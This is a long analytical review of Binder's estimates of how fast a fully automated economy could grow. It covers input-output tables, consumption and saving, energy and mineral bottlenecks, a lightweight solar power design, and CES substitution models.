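Binder also doubles the capital needed to extract minerals and fuels, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. He completes the estimate by adding an average delay of one month before new equipment starts work and six months before new structures do. Each row of the table adds one element to those above it and shows the resulting annual growth rate. In the last row, people consume part of the output.

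| | Current use | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before accounting for consumption, the maximum growth rate is 0.59 a year at emergency use, with a doubling time of 1.2 years, and 0.95 a year at round-the-clock use, with a doubling time of nine months. Machine use affects growth more than any of the corrections do. Moving from current use to 168 hours a week more than doubles the growth rate in every row.

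All these rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of sectors, and in Binder's model it takes several years to reach that mix from today's. They also assume the techniques of 2017. Binder reports considerably faster growth in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where producers can change their methods.

### When people consume part of the output

Binder notes that the United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. The maximum growth rate assumes that an economy reinvests everything, which would leave its owners nothing to live on, so that rate is a ceiling even under full automation.

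To choose a more realistic level of saving, Binder uses a standard model named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. In that model,

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) ÷ *η*.

The discount rate measures how much less the planner values wellbeing for each year it is delayed. The number *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The planner saves less when *η* is high, because extra output is worth less to people who will already be much richer. The last row of the table matches a discount rate of 10% a year and an *η* of 1.5. At emergency use, these values give a growth rate of (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or about 0.32 a year. The economy then reinvests a little over half of its output and doubles in 2.2 years.

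The result depends a good deal on *η*, which Binder reports is between 1 and 2 in most estimates. With the same discount rate, an *η* of 1 gives a doubling time of 1.4 years and an *η* of 2 gives 2.8 years. A discount rate of 10% is high for such models. Binder defends a high rate because a rapid industrial explosion might be dangerous, and a planner who may not survive has less reason to save.

The magazine article has a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvests half of its output doubles every 20 months. This implies growth at half of a maximum rate of about 0.83 per year, so the estimate seems to leave out depletion and construction lags. Growth at half of 0.59 per year gives a doubling time of 28 months.

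Binder doubts that people would consume so much. Suppose two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government that fears its neighbour, or a firm that fears its competitors, may not feel free to consume. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, discusses the same argument, that competition makes it hard to keep growth low. The Ramsey formula models a single planner with no rivals, so we cannot use it to estimate how strong this pressure would be.

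### Other countries, and what broad sectors hide

If a quirk of the American tables favoured fast growth, other countries' tables should give different answers. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using the OECD's tables for 2018. Ireland had a rate of 1.14 a year and the United Kingdom 0.92. Binder excluded Ireland because multinationals book profits there that its factories did not earn, and the United Kingdom because its capital data look faulty. The other 16 range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France and average 0.54, the same as the rate for the United States.

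This is reassuring about the United States, but less so about the method's precision. Germany and France are neighbours with similar technology, so French industry is unlikely to be able to reproduce itself 70% faster than German industry. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in how statisticians value old buildings and machines. Comparing countries also cannot reveal a mistake in the method itself, because it would affect every country alike. The sample does not include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

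The OECD figure for the United States, 0.54, is 11% below the 0.61 from the American tables. Binder attributes the gap to the OECD data having only 45 sectors. A broad sector combines industries that a fast-growing economy needs with others that it doesn't, and the model has to expand them together. With the 398 sectors in the American tables, it can expand machine tools and leave out industries that contribute less. Binder infers that finer tables would raise the figure for the typical OECD country to about 0.6. That is plausible, but the two calculations also use different capital data and different assumptions about what new capital consists of, so the number of sectors may not account for the whole gap.

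Merging sectors can also make the estimated growth rate too high. Suppose an electronics industry sells $95 of ordinary goods and $5 of advanced chips a year. Ordinary goods need $1 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and chips need $5, so the industry average is $1.20. If automation shifts demand so that chips make up half of the industry's output, the average rises to $3. A table that lists only the industry as a whole will still show $1.20, which makes the industry seem easier to expand than it is.

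Binder's model tracks purchases across 398 sectors, but its capital data are less detailed, so it could still miss a bottleneck. Each sector takes its ratio of capital to output from one of about 70 broad industries, so the model gives a chip fab the same capital per dollar of sales as a maker of measuring instruments. Posting as djbinder, Binder doubted that chips would be a bottleneck, since they account for little of the capital that the economy needs, but conceded that the model might miss one "hidden within a larger sector". The obvious test would be to separate chips out and give them their own capital data.

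### Dollars, imports and old data

The tables measure everything in dollars, while the argument is about tonnes and kilowatt-hours. If every buyer paid the same price for steel, measuring it in dollars instead of tonnes would not change the calculated growth rate, just as switching from tonnes to pounds would not. Later price changes would not affect the rate either, because the recipes are fixed.

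A table in dollars can mislead when buyers pay different prices for the same thing. An aluminium smelter usually pays much less for a kilowatt-hour than an office does, so each dollar it spends buys more electricity. The table will then understate how much power heavy industry needs, and heavy industry is the part of the economy that has to expand most. Some of the discount reflects a real saving, because one large customer needs fewer wires than a thousand small ones. Profits make the table overstate what has to be built. The price of an advanced chip, for example, includes a large margin for the company that designed it, and that margin requires no factory capacity.

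Binder argues that the entries are detailed enough to follow physical quantities closely, and points out that in 1945 Leontief used such tables to predict, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950. This is good evidence that the accounts capture real technical relationships, but it covers one product over five years, in an economy whose mix of industries was changing much less than an automated economy's would.

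Imports are harder to deal with. Binder's model assumes a closed economy that makes everything it uses by American methods. Assuming a closed economy is right for the world as a whole, which has nobody to import from. But if the United States mostly buys a product abroad, the recipe for it comes from the plants the country has at home, which may not be typical.

The age of the data matters most for the sectors that have changed most since 2017, most clearly AI data centres. Binder overrode the official figures for these, for example by raising the share of revenue that data-processing firms spend on electricity from 0.8% to 3.8%. Other entries look odd in a robot economy. The data centres still buy advertising, because the firms in the 2017 table did. Such spending slows growth in the model, so removing it would raise the estimate.

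Binder says that the appendices, which contain the method, the OECD comparison and the estimates of mineral depletion, were written with heavy help from AI and are less polished than the main text. For example, the figure 0.54 is labelled a mean in the OECD table and a median in the text below it. The median is about 0.53, so the error makes little difference. Binder has also revised the robot and computing sectors since first publishing the work, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The sources are public and the equation is short, so someone else could rebuild the calculation from scratch, which would be more useful than many small checks.

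### Possible and likely

Even if the calculation is right, it assumes full automation. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the Effective Altruism Forum repost of the podcast interview, Grilo (2026) objected that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

Binder had answered part of this a few weeks earlier by considering what might stop rapid growth once AI can do human work. If one task in 20 still needs people, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Slow adoption by firms would delay growth by a few years. If one country bans the technology, another will take the profits and the military advantage, so a ban would stop growth only if it held in every country permanently.

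At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the argument about leftover tasks holds for only about five years. Production would grow 20-fold in that time, and somebody would have to automate the last tasks by then. The argument also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs and can get to them, which is doubtful for a job at a particular mine in Chile. The argument about bans is stronger for a technology that is cheap to copy than for one that depends on a few chip plants, which governments can find and control.

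None of these answers shows how likely full automation is, so Grilo's objection still holds on that point. Binder mostly concedes this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

The economists Moll and Imas expect slow growth for another reason. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they think that AI's capabilities are already exploding and will continue to, but expect them to raise growth only after long and variable lags. They therefore consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Part of their disagreement with Binder is about what to measure. They forecast GDP, whereas Binder counts physical output and doesn't try to convert it to GDP, since prices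 would change beyond recognition. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), real GDP growth could even fall during full automation and what would otherwise look like an explosion.

But they also disagree about how much a delay matters. Binder treats a few years of slow adoption as negligible because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. In a forecast that covers only the next 10 to 15 years, a delay of that size could change the result. A doubling time of 1.2 years and growth of 5% a year through the 2030s could therefore both be correct, if the machines that Binder assumes come late or spread slowly.

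## Finding the sector that limits growth: energy and minerals

A single growth rate for some 400 sectors does not show which of them limits the others. People usually suspect energy and minerals, because every process uses energy and because mining gets harder as miners deplete the best deposits. Energy is one of several constraints on growth with today's fuels, but it accounts for most of the constraint in an economy that runs on solar power. Minerals hardly slow growth until a particular one runs out.

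### Payback times by sector

Part 4 of Binder's series gives the payback times of individual sectors in two versions of the automated US economy, one that keeps today's fuels and one that replaces fossil fuels with electricity from utility-scale solar panels. Each sector's growth limit is a yearly rate equal to 1 divided by its payback time.

| Sector | Payback, today's fuels | Limit | Payback, solar | Limit |
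|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 88.6 |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 | 19 months | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19.1 | 19 days | 18.9 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 | 19 days | 19.0 |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 days | 21.9 | 17 days | 21.9 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 | 10 days | 35.6 |
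| Whole economy | 10 months | 1.15 | 25 months | 0.48 |

With today's fuels, oil and gas extraction is the slowest sector. On its own it would let the economy double every four weeks, but the whole economy takes seven months because only about 13% of oil and gas output (the growth rate multiplied by the sector's payback time) goes into expanding oil and gas production. The other 87% goes into expanding everything else.

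Energy has the longest payback times, and Binder calls it the most tightly bottlenecked sector. But machine tools take almost as long to pay back as power plants, and the whole economy's payback time is nearly eight times that of oil and gas. As in case A above, most of the delay comes from sectors having to build one another.

The solar economy is closer to case B. Power generation has a payback time of 19 months, about twenty times that of machine tools, and 75% of its output goes into building more generating capacity. It limits growth to 0.64 a year, only a third above the true rate of 0.48. The payback time of the solar farms alone is therefore enough for a fair guess at the economy's doubling time.

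The fossil fuel payback times depend partly on how the tables divide energy into sectors. The tables treat oil wells and power plants as separate sectors, so neither payback time includes the oil and gas used to build power plants. Merging the two sectors would give a payback time longer than the average of the separate ones. Solar power needs no fuel sector, so its 19-month payback time covers nearly all the energy used to supply energy.

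Both growth rates are for a leaner economy than the previous section's, which grew at 0.79 a year with robots, computing and factories at emergency use. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes the buildings, equipment and services that firms need only because people work for them. Offices, shops, office rent and personnel departments disappear. Factory buildings and vehicles stay but cost 10% less without locker rooms and drivers' cabs. Binder is more confident about these savings than about other changes to production methods, though the share of legal and accounting work that would disappear is a crude guess. The leaner economy grows at 1.15 a year on today's fuels.

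These rates also assume that new capital starts producing at once. If construction takes as long as it did in the fastest projects on record, growth on today's fuels drops from 1.15 to 0.88. So the table is better for comparing sectors than for predicting a doubling time.

### If energy were free

One can measure how much a sector matters by making its product free and recalculating. When Binder set every industry's energy inputs to zero, growth on today's fuels rose from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the doubling time fell from seven months to five and a half. The whole economy's payback time fell from 0.87 to 0.67 years, so energy accounts for a little under a quarter of the original payback time.

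Binder concludes that machine tools, steel and other capital goods limit growth once energy is free. They limit it only as a group. Machine tools alone would allow growth of more than 12 a year, so they cannot by themselves hold it to 1.5. Mills, machine makers and builders all need one another's products, and growth beyond 1.5 would require many of them to get by with less capital at the same time.

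The test should give a similar answer for the solar economy, since the two versions differ only in their energy source. Free energy would then raise solar growth from 0.48 to about 1.5, a threefold increase instead of a gain of 30%. This implies that energy accounts for about two-thirds of the solar economy's payback time, so better power plants would help it far more than they would help an economy with plenty of cheap oil.

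### Running short of oil

Cheap oil would not last long in an industrial explosion. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels and that about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings, machines and roads that exist now. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what vehicles and furnaces burn in the meantime. Growing the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the recoverable oil that remains.

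Oil would get expensive well before it ran out. Onshore Middle Eastern fields break even at $27 a barrel, oil sands at $65 and Arctic fields at $90, and the costlier sources generally need more capital per barrel. If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, growth in Part 1's model would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year.

These totals are rough because they assume that the whole economy expands in proportion, whereas a fast-growing economy would mostly expand heavy industry. Other fossil fuels would also last longer. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times the present size, and coal could support an even larger one. Chemical plants can turn either into liquid fuel. Climate limits the use of both fuels more tightly than geology does. At today's costs, Binder expects an economy that didn't burn them to take closer to two years than one to double.

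To estimate how much electrification slows growth, Binder replaced the fossil fuels in the tables with electricity from one source at a time, using cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The table gives annual growth rates at emergency use, before construction lags. The comparable rate for fossil fuels is 0.79.

| Year of costs | Solar without storage | Solar with four-hour batteries | Wind | Nuclear |
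|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2030 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2035 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The rates for solar without storage are misleading on their own, because the calculation assumes factories run day and night, and the panels produce nothing after sunset. Batteries lower the growth rate by a third or more, and four hours of storage still does not cover a night. Wind has a similar problem on calm days. Nuclear plants avoid this problem, but they are slow to build, and the table leaves out construction time.

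Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fossil energy. That is reasonable for vehicles, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines, but generous for furnaces and kilns, which burn fuel for its heat. A fast-growing economy needs many furnaces. With a lower ratio, it would need more power plants and grow more slowly.

The solar figure from Part 4, 0.48, is hard to reconcile with this table. It describes an economy without offices, so it ought to be higher than the 0.61 for panels without storage at 2023 costs. The two calculations must use different costs for solar power, and the second decimal place in either figure means little.

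The headline growth estimate of 0.59 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years, assumes that energy is still fairly cheap. Its allowance for depletion and renewable power lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70 before lags, whereas solar power with batteries lowers it to 0.45, even at 2030 costs. Binder estimates that a fourfold expansion, or two doublings, would largely exhaust the oil.

### A solar farm built to last one year

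A solar economy grows slowly because today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Making them takes that much energy largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors.

That durability is worth little in an economy that doubles every year. After 20 years such an economy would be about a million times larger, and the output of a panel from the first year would be negligible by comparison. A flimsy panel that quickly generates as much energy as it took to make would be a better investment. In Part 4, Binder therefore asks how light a complete solar power system could be if every component had to last only one year.

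The panel in this design is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, replace the silicon. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly.

Making a square metre of this film takes 4.1 megajoules. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel would turn a quarter of that into electricity and lose a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, it would take about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film.

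Storage and transmission lengthen the energy payback time. Factories need power at night and may be far from the desert, so Binder adds iron-air batteries and a high-voltage line with aluminium cables on steel towers. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. With storage and 1,000 km of transmission, the payback time is 10.4 days. Panels account for 17% of the energy needed to build the system, batteries for 19%, and cables, converters and towers for the other 64%. The payback time therefore rises sharply with distance, from about four days if the power is used on site to 28 days if it travels 3,000 km.

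These figures leave out the factories that make the panels and cables. In a slow economy that would hardly matter, because the energy used to build a factory is spread over decades of output. When an economy grows fast, most of its factories are new and have produced little so far, so each panel accounts for a larger share of that energy. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting pot, which takes as much energy to build as passes through it in 16 days. That amount is negligible over a 20-year life but substantial if the average pot is only three weeks old.

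Adding up 36 such processes gives

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154*g*,

where *g* is the growth rate per day. Combining this with the limit of 1 divided by the payback time gives a payback time of 19 days and growth of 0.054 a day, at which the power system doubles in 13 days. Delays in supply and construction lengthen that to 16.

Much of this design has never been built. Laboratories have made two-layer perovskite cells with an efficiency of 28%, but nobody manufactures them on the scale the design requires. The batteries rely on a catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, well short of the nearly 9,000 hours in a year. Claude, an AI model, estimated how much the factories would weigh and how long robots would take to build them, which was two to three weeks for most. Relative to the energy that passes through them, most of these factories hold less capital than their nearest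 equivalents in today's economy, by a factor of up to six, and the delivery trucks hold 19 times less.

Binder's best check on these guesses was to repeat the calculation with the capital that present-day industries use, which raised the doubling time from 13 to 32 days. The result therefore does not depend on assuming lighter factories, though it still depends on assuming that panels and batteries work for a year.

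Even if everything worked, the calculation would give a limit for the energy sector alone. In the free-energy test, growth cannot exceed about 1.5 a year with today's methods in all other sectors, however good the solar panels are, so the economy would still take at least five months to double. Binder suspects that robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy, because they have long supply chains and nobody can work out their minimum requirements from basic physics.

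### How poorer ore slows mining down

Miners generally take the richest ore first. Copper made up about 2% of the ore they dug in 1900 and makes up about 0.5% now, so a tonne of copper requires 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50. Excavators, trucks and grinding mills handle all of that ore. Smelters don't, because mills first turn ore of any grade into a concentrate that is about 30% copper.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the capital that mining and milling need per tonne of metal. Published estimates of the increase in energy use are both lower and higher than this. Fizaine and Court (2015), whom Binder cites, found across 34 metals that halving the grade raises energy use by only about 50%, but their figure includes smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) found a steeper increase than Binder's rule implies for mining and milling alone,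 because mills have to grind poor ore more finely.

Binder estimates that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, machines and cables. If the amount of copper in use keeps pace with the economy, an economy twice the size would need about as much again. The table extends this calculation.

| Size of economy | Copper mined in total | Ore grade at the margin | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne |
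|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 8 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

To judge whether that much copper exists, we need to distinguish reserves, which miners could work profitably today, from resources, which also include poorer and less certain deposits. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a summary for the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), puts world reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine output in 2025 at 23 million. Identified resources still in the ground came to 1.5 billion tonnes in 2015, the date of the latest global assessment, and geologists estimated that another 3.5 billion awaited discovery. (Binder's figure of 2.1 billion for identified resources includes 600 million that miners had already extracted.)

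The first doubling would need 0.8 billion tonnes of new copper, which fits within present reserves. Fivefold growth would need 3.2 billion tonnes, over twice what geologists have identified, so miners would have to find and open a large part of the undiscovered deposits within a few years. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would grow tenfold in four years and need 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the 5 billion in identified and undiscovered deposits combined.

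Another reason to doubt the last row of the table is that it assumes a grade of 0.15% copper, below the practical minimum of about 0.2% that Binder gives for conventional processing. In ordinary rock, at grades below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through other minerals instead of forming separate grains that a mill can pick out, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The geologist Brian Skinner described this barrier in 1976. An economy that grew tenfold would therefore have to use less copper per machine, mainly by switching to aluminium.

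Copper mining is currently too slow even for the first doubling. At the present rate, mines would need 35 years to produce 800 million tonnes. Their output would have to grow many times over before the amount of copper in use could double every year or so.

### Why costlier mining hardly matters

Even so, poorer ore has little effect on the growth rate. Binder started from a growth rate of 0.788 a year, multiplied the capital that different kinds of mines need, and recalculated the rate.

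| Type of mining | Twice the capital | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.643 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.233 |

For the first few doublings, Binder considers it realistic that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much capital, and iron and other ore mines 1.5 times as much. Together these increases lower growth by about 0.02 a year and lengthen the doubling time by about a week. The rows for metals alone suggest a reduction closer to 0.01.

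The effect is small because mining is a small part of the economy. It makes up about 1% of US output, according to Binder, and roughly 4% of the supply chain for new capital. Most of the metal that a growing economy needs is steel, and iron ore is so plentiful that a tenfold increase in extraction would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most 40%. Tripling the cost of building a mine that makes up a thousandth of the economy would have little effect on the economy as a whole.

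Binder's test raised only the capital that mines need, but poorer ore also takes more electricity and diesel per tonne. Calvo and colleagues (2016), whom Binder cites, found that ore grades at Chilean copper mines fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 while energy use rose by 46%, though higher output may explain part of the rise. Omitting this extra energy matters most in a solar economy, where energy is already the main constraint. Including it would probably not change the conclusion for metals, since even a 20-fold increase in the capital for copper mines lowers growth by only 0.04 a year.

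A metal's small share of output is a good reason to think it won't limit growth, but only while more capital still yields more metal. Copper below the mineralogical barrier is an example of where that condition fails. A metal can make up a ten-thousandth of the economy's costs and still stop production if nobody can get more of it and nothing can replace it.

### Metals that come with other metals

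Mines cannot easily produce more of some metals, even if buyers offer higher prices. One example is cobalt, which is used in many batteries and comes almost entirely from mines for other metals. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026) reports that 78% of mined cobalt comes from copper mines, 22% from nickel mines, and only about 1% from cobalt mines. World reserves are 11 million tonnes, out of about 25 million tonnes of resources on land.

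This causes no trouble as long as the economy needs copper, nickel and cobalt in constant proportions, because the supply of cobalt then grows along with the other two. But if battery makers want more cobalt and demand for copper does not rise, a higher cobalt price does little to increase cobalt supply, since most of a copper mine's income comes from copper. Replacing copper with aluminium could even make cobalt scarcer, because fewer copper mines would open.

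Input-output tables are a poor tool for finding such limits. Leontief's equations treat each product as made separately, so the model can increase the output of one metal without the others. Von Neumann's model allows a process to have several outputs, so it could describe a mine that yields copper and cobalt together. The American tables that Binder uses also divide metal mining into only two sectors, so they don't list cobalt separately from other ores.

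The same problem is more extreme for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. They occur together in roughly fixed ratios, and dysprosium, which keeps the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures, is one of the least abundant. To supply enough dysprosium for a much larger economy, miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times as much rare-earth material and discard or store most of the rest. Binder estimates that a tenfold economy would need seven times as much mining capital per tonne of dysprosium. Robots could use ferrite magnets, which contain no dysprosium, but these have about a tenth of the magnetic energy of rare-earth magnets the same size.

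So far, governments have restricted the supply of these metals more abruptly than geology has. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 73% of the world's cobalt and Indonesia another 14%, according to USGS's *Cobalt* (2026). Congo banned cobalt exports from February to September 2025 (USGS, *Cobalt in November 2025*, 2026). In April 2025, China tightened its export controls on dysprosium, terbium and five other rare-earth elements. The controls were still in force in November, although some exporters had begun to receive general licences, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). Calculations for the whole world leave out such restrictions between countries. A country trying to double its economy every year could run into them long before any ore body ran out.

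Manufacturers already avoid cobalt in many batteries by using lithium iron phosphate, which holds a significant share of the market. The minimal solar design has fewer obvious substitutes for the cesium and iodine in its perovskite. A system of 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present power use, would need about 56,000 tonnes of cesium and 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. At that rate, known reserves of both would run out between 60 and 70 terawatts, less than two doublings from 18 terawatts. If capacity doubled every 16 days, it would reach that point in about a month.

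Iodine is the easier problem, because seawater contains enormous amounts of it and the only obstacle to extracting it is higher cost. Cesium hardly has an industry to expand. Tuck (2026), in *Cesium*, another USGS summary, estimates that the US consumes no more than a few tonnes of cesium chemicals a year. One Canadian mine produced cesium intermittently in 2025. Most of the planned projects would extract it as a by-product of lithium or rubidium. Rubidium is the closest chemical substitute, but it is no easier to get. Cesium reserves might grow with demand, since few people have had reason to look for a metal with so small a market, and geologists know of cesium in brines, clays and hot-spring deposits.

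Binder's quantities cover building the system once, but the panels last only a year, so owners would have to keep replacing them. Without recycling, an 18-terawatt system would use up the cesium reserves in a little over three years, even if it never grew.

If engineers can design a panel without cesium, it would not have to be especially good, because panels account for so little of the energy used to build the system. If the new panel took twice as much energy to make for the same power, the payback time would rise from about ten days to twelve.

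## Letting one input replace another in the model

Cable makers can switch from copper to aluminium, and robot makers can use ferrite magnets instead of rare-earth ones. A model with fixed proportions leaves out such switches, so it may exaggerate how much a slow input holds back the rest of the economy. Economists who study automation mostly use formulas in which one input can gradually replace another. Their forecasts range from growth barely faster than today's to growth that explodes within decades. The differences depend partly on how easily inputs replace one another, but even more on whether the economy can build the slow input.

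### The CES function

The usual formula is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two inputs, output is

*Y* = [*aX*₁^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*X*₂^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

*X*₁ and *X*₂ are the quantities of the two inputs, and *a* is the weight of the first. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how readily producers switch between the inputs when prices change. If the first input's price rises 10% relative to the second's, the ratio of *X*₁ to *X*₂ falls by about 5% when *σ* is 0.5 and about 20% when *σ* is 2.

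As the elasticity approaches 0, the formula comes to require the inputs in fixed proportions, and with equal weights output is the smaller of the two quantities. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *X*₁^*a* × *X*₂^(1 − *a*), in which each input keeps a constant share of total cost. With infinite elasticity, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their weighted average. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

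If two inputs with equal weights both start at 1 unit and grow at continuous rates of 10% and 70% a year, after five years there are 1.6 units of the slow input and 33 of the fast one.

| Elasticity | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Growth rate in year 5 | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 13% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 40% | 40% |
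| 2 | 12.4 | 302 | 59% | 70% |

Output grows at an average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of total cost. Those shares stay constant only at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the slow input's price rises enough as it gets scarcer to lift its share of cost from 50% to 95% in five years, and growth falls towards 10%. At an elasticity of 2, producers replace enough of the slow input that its share falls to 18%, and growth rises towards 70%.

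When the inputs are complements, substitution raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can never exceed twice what fixed proportions would allow, and it has nearly reached that limit after ten years. The limit rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, reaching 512 times the fixed-proportions level at 0.9. The fast input's share of cost then takes 33 years to fall to 10%, compared with less than four years at 0.5. Two modellers who agree that the slow input eventually sets the growth rate can therefore still make very different forecasts for the next thirty years.

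### When the economy can build the slow input

The example takes both growth rates as given. That is reasonable for land and for human workers, whose numbers do not depend on how many machines a country builds. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the urban and built-up area at about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. An economy that needed such land in fixed proportion to its output could double about six times before running out of habitable land.

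If the slow input is instead power plants and the fast one is robots, the 10% only reflects what investors chose to build. After five years they own 1.6 units of power plants and 33 of robots. If a unit of either costs the same to build, the same money could have bought 17.4 units of each, and output would be 17.4 at every elasticity, including zero. Investors who could build more power plants would therefore not let them fall so far behind.

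A slow sector can still hold growth back if its capital is expensive to reproduce. Imagine an economy in which $1 of yearly output requires $1 of power plants and $1 of robots, nothing wears out, and owners reinvest everything. The capital pays for itself in two years, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year and doubles in 1.4 years. Now suppose power plants become four times as expensive to build, while the two inputs keep equal weights in the CES function.

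| Elasticity | Power plants per robot, compared with before | Capital for $1 of yearly output | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $5.00 | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | $4.50 | 0.22 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1/4 | $4.00 | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 1/16 | $3.20 | 0.31 | 2.2 years |

The elasticity still affects the answer, but far less than before. Moving from fixed proportions to an elasticity of 0.5 shortens the doubling time here by only a few months, and it also makes little difference in the long run when the slow input's growth is taken as given. Even an elasticity of 2 does not restore the original growth rate. Because no input is stagnant here, growth does not sink towards a stagnant input's rate at any elasticity.

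In each row, producers choose a new ratio of power plants to robots once. They have no reason to change it again while costs stay the same, so from then on the economy behaves as if it had fixed proportions. Paul Samuelson proved a general version of this, the non-substitution theorem, in *Abstract of a Theorem Concerning Substitutability in Open Leontief Models* (1951). He assumed that each industry makes one product, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that labour is the only input industries cannot make. Under those conditions, even though firms are free to substitute, the cheapest mix of inputs for each product does not depend on which products people want. If buyers demand more steel and less cloth, the steel industry expands using the same mix of inputs, and relative prices do not change.

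Samuelson's original theorem has no durable capital. With capital, the cheapest recipes also depend on the interest rate, but that rate is constant in balanced growth. The same reasoning applies under full automation, where labour is also a product. A table of fixed recipes can therefore describe balanced growth correctly even if producers could easily substitute one input for another, provided that it lists the recipes they would choose.

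That condition is hard to meet, because the 2017 tables list recipes that suited American wages and interest rates, and full automation would change both. The theorem also fails for joint products, such as copper and cobalt, and for economies that depend on several things they cannot make, such as land and cesium, because the relative scarcity of those things changes as the economy expands. Nor does it cover the first years after automation, when machines are still scarce and firms have reason to economise on them.

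### Human labour as the slow input

Most well-known models treat human labour as the input that cannot keep up. Aghion, Jones and Jones divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Machines replace people entirely within an automated task, but the tasks are complements. They set the pace of automation in advance. As goods from automated tasks become cheap, the tasks that still need people absorb a growing share of spending, which is known as Baumol's cost disease. Growth can then stay moderate even when automation is nearly complete, but it can explode if machines take over every task in both production and research.

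In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) keep the tasks but have firms automate each one once machines do it more cheaply than people. Better machines and new ideas make this happen sooner, and the extra output funds more research. They call the tasks that still hold output back "weak links." Their January draft uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. In its baseline simulation, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

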